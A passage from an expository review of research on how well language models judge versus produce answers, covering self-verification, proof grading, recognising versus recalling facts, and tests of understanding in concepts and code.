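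The difficulty of the distractors matters as well as the number of mixed questions. Jiang and colleagues showed this by making their wrong candidates easier to spot. On TriviaQA they replaced them with correct answers to other questions, so that a question about an actor might have a battle among its candidates. In mathematics they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. The right candidates stayed the same, so the best possible score did too. Selection now beat generation by a wide margin on TriviaQA, and D improved for every model tested in mathematics. The same models can therefore appear to have no advantage at selection or a large one, depending on which wrong answers they see. (The researchers also found larger gains in two models with a different training objective, which bears on the causes of the gap.)

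### Models that already check their work

Many models released since 2024 are *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. This working often includes checks, which makes their generation score harder to interpret.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models as solvers and judges on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, sudoku and factual questions. They measured how much a judge would help if a model kept answering until the judge accepted an answer:

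gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 12 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are correct, or 82%, which is a gain of 22 points over the original 60%. If the judge accepted every answer, the gain would be zero.

Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate judges. But the reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while some older models did gain. Lu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models had already checked their answers while solving the problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

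Searching for phrases is a crude way to measure checking, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. The explanation is still plausible. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can find, those left in its final answer are mostly ones it can't, so asking it to look again won't help much. Its generation score then includes some evaluation, so a small difference between the two scores doesn't mean the model is bad at evaluating. The decline is also partly due to limited room for improvement, since a model that already gets 95% of its answers right can gain at most five points.

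Reasoning may also leave fewer questions on which some of a model's attempts are right and others wrong. If every attempt makes the same mistake, a judge has no correct answer to pick. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical. On problems with open-ended answers, the models produced 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off.

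Evidence also suggests that models are too lenient with their own mistakes in particular. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or a related model, and slightly less likely to accept them from an unrelated one. A generally lenient judge would accept many wrong answers from any source, so judges need to be tested on both their own errors and other models' errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) makes this comparison with six models that answered questions about medical images. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

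The type of problem matters too. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in questions of fact. Unlike a completed sudoku, a fact is usually hard to check without already knowing it.

### Right answers with faulty working

Judging a solution's reasoning is harder than judging its final answer, since bad reasoning can still reach the right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examines how reasoning models grade such solutions. The models often solved the problem themselves, confirmed that the final answers matched, and then either missed the faulty step or noticed something odd about it and made up a justification. This leniency disappeared when the final answer was wrong. The evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, or summaries of it, which may not reflect what determined their verdicts.

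A judge that works this way is good at grading answers but not the arguments behind them, because it uses its ability to solve the problem as a shortcut. This shortcut fails when a flawed argument reaches the right answer.

In a related test, Madiraju (2026, *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*) deleted a required step from worked solutions to school mathematics problems and had four models judge whether the answer followed. The models accepted between 78% and 99% of these solutions, and correctly accepted at least 96.7% of the intact ones. If every deleted step counts as an error the judge should have caught, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 51% and 59%, about as poor as PaLM-2's on trivia.

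However, it isn't clear that a deleted step should count as an error. Suppose Ana buys four boxes of six pens and gives five pens away. A solution that starts with "24 − 5 = 19" omits the multiplication, but most teachers would agree that the answer follows. Madiraju accepts that passing such solutions is defensible when a reader can infer the missing step. The test also included no solutions with plain arithmetic errors, so it didn't show whether the judges could reject clearly wrong solutions.

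Qwen2.5-3B replied "valid" almost every time, so we can learn very little from its verdicts. The largest judge, Gemma-4-26B, objected to 29% of solutions that contained an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step, so it seems to have been better at noticing additions than omissions. All four judges were small by 2026 standards. The study is evidence that small models overlook gaps in an argument, but it can't show that they judge worse than they solve, because there are no scores for their solving.

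### Whether stronger models still show the reversal

The reversal shrinks as models become more capable, and it is absent in the best recent tests of strong models. Jiang and colleagues saw this trend in 2024, when they found that D tended to be higher in stronger models of the same type. Later work on mathematical proofs shows the trend more clearly.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly all problems, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

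The writing score is an easy baseline to beat. A judge that approved every step would agree with the experts only on the correct steps, so its judging score would equal the model's writing score. A higher judging score shows only that the model did better than approving every step would. Balanced accuracy is a fairer test, and by that measure GPT-5 scored 86.5% on individual steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6% across solutions from all three models.

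The contrast is sharper for whole solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, but its balanced accuracy at telling correct solutions from flawed ones was 78.2%. Even allowing for the 50% that guessing would give, it was much better at judging solutions than at writing them.

The weaker the judge, the closer it came to accepting every step. The two scores that Pandit and colleagues give for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones. Acceptance bias explains much of why weak models look like bad judges, but it isn't universal. When 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents in *VerifierBench* (2026), every model erred towards rejecting valid solutions.

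A model that gets better at judging may not catch more of its own mistakes, because those mistakes can also become harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

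In the same experiments, better solvers were better judges overall, but this relationship was much weaker on hard problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. Judges often worked out their own solution to compare with the one they were given, and on hard problems their own was frequently wrong. In one set of hard problems, such mistakes caused 39% of the judges' rejections of correct solutions. A model may therefore misjudge a hard problem for the same reason that it would fail to solve it, which limits its ability to judge but doesn't mean that it solves problems better than it judges them.

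Leniency persists in some strong models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compares human and automated marks for proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human markers gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0% of the available marks, but the model gave them 58.9%. Bias towards its own work can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same proofs 66.1%. GPT-5.4 matched the human total of 47.0%, though it may have disagreed with the human markers on individual proofs.

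Some of the remaining shortfall comes from the judges' instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that a set of specialised prompts raised smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But more detailed instructions can make a judge worse. In one case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a human marker gave a flawed proof 1 point out of 7, and GPT-5 Mini graded it 16 times under each of two prompts. Under the simpler prompt, GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 2.94 and wrote that a crucial step had no justification. Under the fuller prompt, which included a marking scheme, it called the proof correct and complete and gave it 7 every time.

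## Facts that models recognise before they can produce them

Experiments by Davidson and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it, and remain able to recognise it for longer. The order reverses when a fact changes. The initial gap may be surprising, since a fact is hard to check without already knowing it.

### Learning and forgetting invented facts

Nobody outside the companies knows how often a given fact appears in a commercial model's training data. To control this, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and stated each one in ten differently worded sentences. They trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

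The researchers trained the models only on statements. After every pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure, accept a proposed cure that was true, and reject one that was false. To catch models that simply agree, they asked each grading question twice, once as "is this correct?" and once as "is this incorrect?" They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, in case the models had begun to link it with every disease. Accuracy on these control questions barely changed.

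All eight models recognised facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could grade answers well above chance while naming almost none of them itself. More training usually closed the gap, though Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, fell steadily throughout and did not show the gap.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Generation accuracy collapsed, while grading accuracy declined more slowly and levelled off. Guessing alone would keep grading accuracy near 50%, but it can't explain why that accuracy fell less in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

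In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with real facts. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, its score on open trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores barely changed. But of 300 newly failed answers they examined, 77% were in the wrong format or too wordy for the strict marking. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of them, so much of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the model answered. This is less of a concern for the invented facts, because that marking only checked whether the answer contained the right name.

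### Stored facts that models can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article text leading up to it. By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts, but without extra thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Some of that difference comes from the definitions, since a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four of the others.

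Reversed questions give better evidence that models can recognise facts they can't produce. A model that can say Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club may be unable to say which famous band first played there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the models chose from four options, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Guessing can't produce this pattern, because it helps equally in both directions. However, the wrong options for the reversed questions may have been easier to rule out.

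Hints can also help models produce answers they otherwise miss. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that giving a model the first token of an answer corrected about 60% of the failures that extra thinking could also fix, and 27% to 34% of the rest. The first token narrows the possible answers, so some of these corrections may be correct guesses.

### When a fact changes

In their last experiment with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training the models. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to grade the two answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

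Generation is now more accurate than grading. Suppose a model always names the new cure, scoring 100% at generation, but says yes to both the new cure and the old one when grading. If the old cure is the distractor, the model accepts every correct answer and rejects no wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. This reversal occurs within a single model, and a test that used another invented drug as the distractor would miss it.

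This happens because the new training sentences affect generation and yes/no questions differently. When a model generates an answer, the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so every sentence that makes the new name more likely makes the old one less likely in the same position. But the new sentences never mention Hoibalbali, so they don't train the model to change its answer to "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" from yes to no. Real updates are often similar, because reports of a new champion rarely add that the previous one is no longer champion.

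Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake. A disease can have two cures, and one of the training sentences calls Hoibalbali "a cure" rather than "the cure", so a model that accepts both drugs is consistent with its training sentences. The result would be more convincing if the test used only facts with one possible answer, such as the capital of a country.

Adding denials to the training data may not solve the problem. *Negation Neglect* describes training a large Qwen model on documents that made false claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that they were false. The rate at which the model treated the claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as without the warnings (92.4%). Naming the real winner helped more but still left the rate at 39.9%, according to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even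 after explicit warnings that they're false*. These experiments tested new falsehoods rather than outdated facts the model had already learned, but they suggest that a sentence denying the old answer could reinforce it.

Longer and more varied training material can change how a model grades text as well as what it generates. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents for each false fact, with supporting background. The model then used most of these facts and usually failed to identify them as false when asked to criticise a text that contained them. The exceptions were false facts that contradict basic knowledge. For example, after training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false in a text.

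Editing a model's weights can produce the same conflict within a single reply. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its reply gave the new location, then retracted it and went back to Paris. Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself this way in 4% to 29% of replies to direct questions, depending on the editing method. The rate fell to near zero when the prompt included a story explaining the change.

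### Sports scores, share prices and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models had read, so they chose real facts with different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor grade the most obscure facts, could grade but not reliably produce those with moderate coverage, and could do both for those with the most coverage. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes a similar progression for generation alone. Across 38 models, recall started near its lowest level, rose with model size and the amount of training text on a topic, and then levelled off.

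The basketball scores from around 2013, which GPT 5.4 graded better than it produced, fall in the middle range. The researchers imagine two users, Alice and Bob, who disagree about one of these scores when Alice is right. Asking GPT 5.4 for the score is no better than a coin toss. If they ask it to grade each score separately, its rates of accepting true scores (80%) and rejecting false ones (88%) give four possible outcomes:

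| GPT 5.4 accepts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both scores | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither score | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

GPT 5.4 settles the dispute about 73% of the time, and 97% of those decisions favour Alice. Multiplying the rates assumes that errors on the two scores are independent. Without that assumption, Alice's chance of winning outright could be between 68% and 80%. If they toss a coin whenever GPT 5.4 accepts both or neither, Alice wins 84% of the time, whether or not the errors are independent.

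That 84% is the model's balanced accuracy, which needs correcting for guessing before it is compared with the 50% for generation. One simple correction is to subtract the share of false scores the model accepted (12%) from the share of true scores it accepted (80%). This gives 68%, so grading is still ahead by 18 percentage points. Some of that lead may reflect partial knowledge, because the false scores were off by only one to ten points, and a model that remembered a score roughly could reject many of them.

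The same correction removes most of the gap in the overall results. The figures below are averages over the three datasets, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Answers produced | True answers accepted | False answers rejected | Grading corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22 |
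| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude from scores not corrected for guessing that *distillation*, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap between grading and generation. A model can score zero on generation but still grade some answers correctly by guessing, so the raw gap tends to grow as a model knows less. After correction, the grading score is at most two points above the generation score in any of the six models, and below it in three. Grading's lead on older basketball games probably disappears in the average because the models were so poor at rejecting false lottery numbers. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false lottery result 40% of the time. Refusals also affect the gap, since GPT 5.4 nano declined most requests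 to produce the less-covered facts but never declined to grade one.

The evidence is firmer that smaller Gemini models are more inclined to agree. The largest model rejected 83% of false answers and the smallest only 56%, while the share of true answers they accepted fell only from 82% to 78%.

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left generation almost unchanged. It mainly made the GPT models accept more answers, both true and false. GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of true answers, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%. This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues, who found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not otherwise recall. However, they compared thinking with no thinking, rather than two levels of effort. Their facts may also be easier to reach by recalling related ones. Recalling other things about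 Oasis could help a model remember the Boardwalk, but few other facts would help it recall a particular day's closing share price.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the multi-verse state in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They proposed a wrong song for a given week and position, either a random song from the top ten or the song that held the same position up to five weeks earlier or later. The odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for the song from a nearby week than for the random song in both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the effect was strongest one week away.

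This test avoids the problem of facts with two right answers, because only one song holds each position in a given week. But the errors may come from confusion over dates rather than from outdated facts that the models still retain. If outdated facts were the cause, songs from earlier weeks should mislead the models more often than songs from later weeks. That was true of GPT 5.4, but earlier and later songs misled Gemini 3 Flash about equally.

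### Three kinds of gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found almost no advantage for evaluation on factual questions. They had Qwen-2 models answer each question many times and kept the answers the models graded highest. The gain in accuracy was under one percentage point at every model size. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models already knew these facts too well for a gap to remain. That is hard to reconcile with the largest model's accuracy of 41%, unless it knew some facts thoroughly and had learned almost nothing about the others. A simpler explanation is that the tests used different wrong answers. Davidson's team supplied altered answers, while Song's team had the models grade their own mistakes, which are likely to be harder to reject.

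Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between generation and evaluation:

- **Factual** gaps are between recalling a fact and recognising it. Researchers can mark the answers objectively and trace the knowledge to particular training sentences.
- **Computational** gaps arise where finding a solution is harder than checking one. Marking is still objective, but the ability draws on many scattered training examples.
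- **Aesthetic** gaps concern quality, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it. Quality is hard to mark objectively, and its sources in the training data are more diffuse still.

They use this division to reconcile their results with the 2023 paradox, arguing that West and colleagues tested a different kind of task, which may depend on different mechanisms. They don't explain why the gaps point in opposite directions. Part of the conflict disappears because West and colleagues compared models with people. GPT 5.4 could grade basketball scores better than it produces them and still grade them worse than a fan who remembers just as many. Subject matter alone can't explain the rest, since the gap reverses on purely factual questions in the multi-verse state.

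All the facts in these experiments take a single step to recall. Davidson and colleagues left out questions such as "Who is the mayor of the city where this author was born?" to keep memory separate from reasoning. A model may have to work out the city first whether it is grading an answer to that question or producing one, so recognition could have a smaller advantage there.

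## Explaining, using and answering questions as tests of understanding

Someone can know that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 without understanding anything further, because the fact doesn't apply to other cases. By contrast, a person who understands a concept such as the haiku can define it, write a haiku about any subject and tell haikus from other poems. Studies of understanding in models test abilities like these, or ask a model about the content of something it wrote. Models fail such tests, but many of the failures have explanations other than a lack of understanding. In code, where answers are easiest to check, the best models fail much less often than those of 2023 did.

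### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam can test people's understanding while covering only a tiny part of a subject, because people tend to misunderstand a subject in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a *keystone* when people can answer them correctly only if they understand the concept.

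In the formal version, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that, for every f in F_h,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⟹ f = f*

This guarantee covers only the interpretations in F_h. A model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would, and so get every keystone question right but others wrong. The questions it gets wrong are *potemkins*, named after the legendary Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

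In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not. The model judged rhymes better than it wrote them, which is the usual pattern.

In the main experiment, the keystone was a single definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly. The model had to classify examples ("is this a slant rhyme?"), generate an example under constraints, such as a text about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity", or edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions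 that a model got wrong.

The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but these figures are not on the same scale. Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task, to make a rate of 1 mean chance level. The models actually misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. However, it then halves the generation and editing rates as well, which the researchers had never doubled. Plain error rates, averaged over the seven models, look like this:

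| Domain | Examples misclassified | Generation tasks failed | Editing tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The study compares explaining a concept with applying it. This differs from comparing producing with judging, because applying a concept here includes generating and editing examples, which are both forms of generation. Whether the models were better at producing or judging varied by field. In psychology, they wrote acceptable examples 84% of the time but classified examples correctly only 65% of the time. In game theory, they classified 79% correctly but wrote acceptable examples only 29% of the time.

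Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks. The game theory prompts often added numerical demands, such as a 3×3 payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). A model could understand the concept and still get the numbers wrong. One demand for symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs, was that no number appear twice in the table. Taken literally, this is impossible, because whatever one player earns, the other earns when they swap choices.

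The psychology questions had a different problem. The models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer key was a majority vote among three experts. It is often arguable whether a post shows "naive cynicism", so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements with the experts.

### Whether people would pass

A potemkin is by definition a mistake that no person with the right keystone answers would make, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people. They give only selected examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would avoid. The LessWrong post points out that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, and that other people can give examples of a concept they can't define. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. That seems right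 for haikus but is less obvious for mixed strategy equilibria.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection that defining a concept correctly is too weak a test of understanding. In a supplementary analysis, they also required correct classifications and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Assuming independent errors, a model that was right 90% of the time would answer all ten correctly for only about 35% of concepts.

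The definition also makes understanding all or nothing, because one wrong answer makes f differ from f*. A person who knows what a haiku is can still miscount syllables. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. Kepler understood something about planetary orbits, and Newton understood more when he showed that elliptical orbits follow from an inverse-square law of force. By that standard, a model that correctly classifies four out of five game theory examples has a partial understanding of game theory rather than a fake one.

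The underlying idea that models make different mistakes from people has better support. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether standard measures of a program's complexity, developed with human readers in mind, could predict which programs a model would misread. Given one program a model read correctly and one it misread, these measures would identify the misread one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor trained directly on the programs reached 86%, so the mistakes followed a pattern that the standard measures capture poorly. An exam that targets the mistakes people make may therefore miss those that models make.

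### Whether models agree with their own examples

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues tested for item-level inconsistency. They had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether each of its texts was an example. On average the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time (0.22 on the doubled scale). The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. R1 still failed 39% of the constrained generation tasks, so its consistency doesn't mean that it applied the concepts correctly.

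A second automated test gave a much worse result. Each model answered an exam question correctly, wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded both its answers and versions with a deliberate error. In about 31% of cases, either the grade or the answer was wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because every disagreement reveals a mistake, while a wrong answer that the model approves goes uncounted. This reasoning supports 31%, but not the doubled figure of 0.62 that they report. The grading prompt also told the model to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was completely correct, which could have led strict models to reject good answers.

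Nobody seems to have rerun these tests on models from 2026. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports mixed results on a related gap, between how well models recognise people's mental states and how well they apply that knowledge. The gap was large on one benchmark. On another it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model scored 7.3 points higher at applying than at recognising.

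### Asking what a program does

Code is the clearest case for testing a model's understanding with questions, because running a program shows what it does. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied incorrect programs that look plausible, which they call *counterfeits*. One was supposed to check whether any two words in a list have the same length, but it compared each word with itself, so it returned "True" for every list that wasn't empty.

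The study mainly tested open models such as CodeLlama, with some tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All of these models are long out of date. They first graded equal numbers of correct programs and counterfeits. Most models graded about 60% of the programs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and their mistakes were mainly accepting counterfeits. GPT-4 graded about 80% correctly and was not biased towards accepting programs.

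The models then had to predict a program's output without seeing the problem it was meant to solve. On counterfeits, they often gave the output that a correct program would have produced. They had apparently worked out what the program was for and inferred the output from that. When the researchers told the models that a program was wrong and asked for a repair, the models usually succeeded less often than they would have by writing a new program.

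GPT-3.5 once approved a program that checked brackets only by counting whether there were as many closing brackets as opening ones. The specification also required each closing bracket to come after its opening bracket, and GPT-3.5 followed this requirement when asked to write the function itself. Across problems, how easily a model solved a problem had almost no relation to how well it graded programs for that problem. But models had no more trouble with their own counterfeits than with those of other models.

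In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), models had to find an input that would make a faulty program fail. They often couldn't, even when they had a correct solution to compare the program with. This is harder than answering a simple question because the model has to find the right question to ask.

*ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) tested models' understanding of correct programs. Five models solved programming problems from HumanEval, which is fairly easy, and LiveCodeBench, which comes from programming contests. They then predicted the outputs of their own solutions without running them.

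| Model | HumanEval: own programs predicted correctly | LiveCodeBench: own programs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 57.3% |
| o1, low effort | 96.1% | 61.6% |
| o1, high effort | 97.4% | 64.0% |

Gao and colleagues describe how far the scores fall below 100% as a gap between generation and reasoning. They had kept only the problems that all five models solved, so generation scored 100% by design. This filtering hardly matters on HumanEval, where 152 of the original 164 problems remained. A bigger problem is that a model got credit for a program only if it predicted the output of every test correctly, and programs on LiveCodeBench had nearly 15 tests on average. The paper's scores are consistent with o1 at high effort predicting anywhere from 64% of the individual outputs correctly, if it got every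 output wrong on the programs it failed, to about 97.5%, if it got just one wrong on each.

Every model did best on its own programs. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own but between 49% and 55% on other models' programs for the same problems. Gu and colleagues found no such advantage, perhaps because their models were looking at faulty code. A familiar style could help a model follow a program without helping it notice the mistake.

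### What the newest results add

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested more recent models on 371 programs that the models had not written. For each program they chose one input that makes it run briefly and another that makes it run longer. One program runs its loop five times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. They also asked the models for the values of each program's variables partway through the longer run.

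OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning effort, predicted 93.0% of the outputs on short runs and 77.0% on long ones. It gave the right variable values about 65% of the time. With minimal reasoning, it scored only 46.2% on short runs.

Since the code is identical in both runs, some of the errors on long runs must come from losing track rather than from misunderstanding the code. Few people could follow a loop 1,002 times without a slip, even if they understood it. Across all the models and settings, switching to the long input turned 528 correct answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. But the long inputs also changed which parts of some programs ran, so length isn't the only possible cause. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about one routine from a real software library, and no other setting answered any correctly.

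Training can also narrow the gap. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on plain-language descriptions of programs running, then rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. After training, one of them, Meta's Code World Model (CWM), correctly predicted 80.2% and 86.5% of the outputs of its own programs on two sets of contest problems, compared with 57.7% and 68.6% for the standard CWM. Maimon and colleagues conclude that models can reliably predict what their own code will do, contrary to what Gu and colleagues had found.

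### From a failed question to missing understanding

Many discussions of these failures rely on an argument with two premises:

1. Anyone who understands something they have produced can answer simple questions about it.
2. The model can't answer simple questions about what it has produced.
3. Therefore, the model does not understand what it has produced.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. *The Generative AI Paradox* assumes that people can answer questions about their own writing, which is a version of the first premise. Three human cases help show where the argument works.

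A native speaker of English can say and understand "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" without being able to state the rule that makes "are" correct. Failing a question about grammar is therefore compatible with understanding the sentence, and the first premise is false if its "simple questions" include questions about rules. The premise is much more plausible for questions about content, because the same speaker can say what is on the table and whether there is more than one key.

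A strong chess player may make a good move and be unable to explain it beyond saying that it felt right. But if someone asks what she would do if her opponent took the knight, she can show them on the board. Questions that test understanding must therefore allow for answers in practice as well as in words. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how the novelist Vladimir Nabokov had his students draw the layout of Dr Jekyll's house to test whether they had understood the book. Since producing something can also show understanding, a failure to answer questions has to be weighed against successful production.

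The argument works best for a tourist who reads "Where is the station?" aloud from a phrasebook in a language he doesn't speak. His sentence is correct, but he can't say which word means "station" or change the sentence to ask for the hospital. Someone who hands in a program that an AI model wrote may have a milder form of this problem. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), all 33 programmers said they generally understand generated code less well than code they wrote themselves, but about half reported no difference on the study's tasks.

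The second premise is that the model *can't* answer, which is a stronger claim than that it didn't. The speaker who doesn't know what a subject is might fail the question "Is the subject plural?" but pass "Is there more than one key?" The chess player might fail with ten seconds to think but succeed with a minute. The tourist fails however the question is worded and however long he has. To establish the second premise, researchers would need to vary the questions and conditions and show that the model still fails, as the tourist does.

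When researchers vary the conditions, the results often change. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on short runs doubled with more reasoning. *Can MLLMs Decode the Creative Leap?* (2026) describes a picture puzzle that GPT-5.5 solved with the right chain of associations, from a monk to a "wooden fish" (a temple drum) to wood. In a separate task on the same puzzle, the researchers gave the model the answer and asked how the picture led to it, and its explanation was fluent but wrong. This is one chosen case, but it shows that a failed explanation doesn't prove that a model can't give the right one.

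Some questions are also less simple than they look. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions of technical terms, including some that the researchers had altered to make them false. One original definition described spare components that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The altered version stopped after "occurs", and a model supplied the missing words itself and accepted the definition. A charitable human reader might well do the same. Sometimes, though, a model pointed out the problem while reasoning and still accepted the definition, which is harder to excuse.

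Even if both premises hold for a particular question, the conclusion should cover only what that question tests. A model that fails to notice that a line of a program compares each word with itself has misunderstood that line, but it may still understand what the program is for. The wrong outputs in Gu and colleagues' experiment suggest that the model often did.

### Knowing how and knowing that

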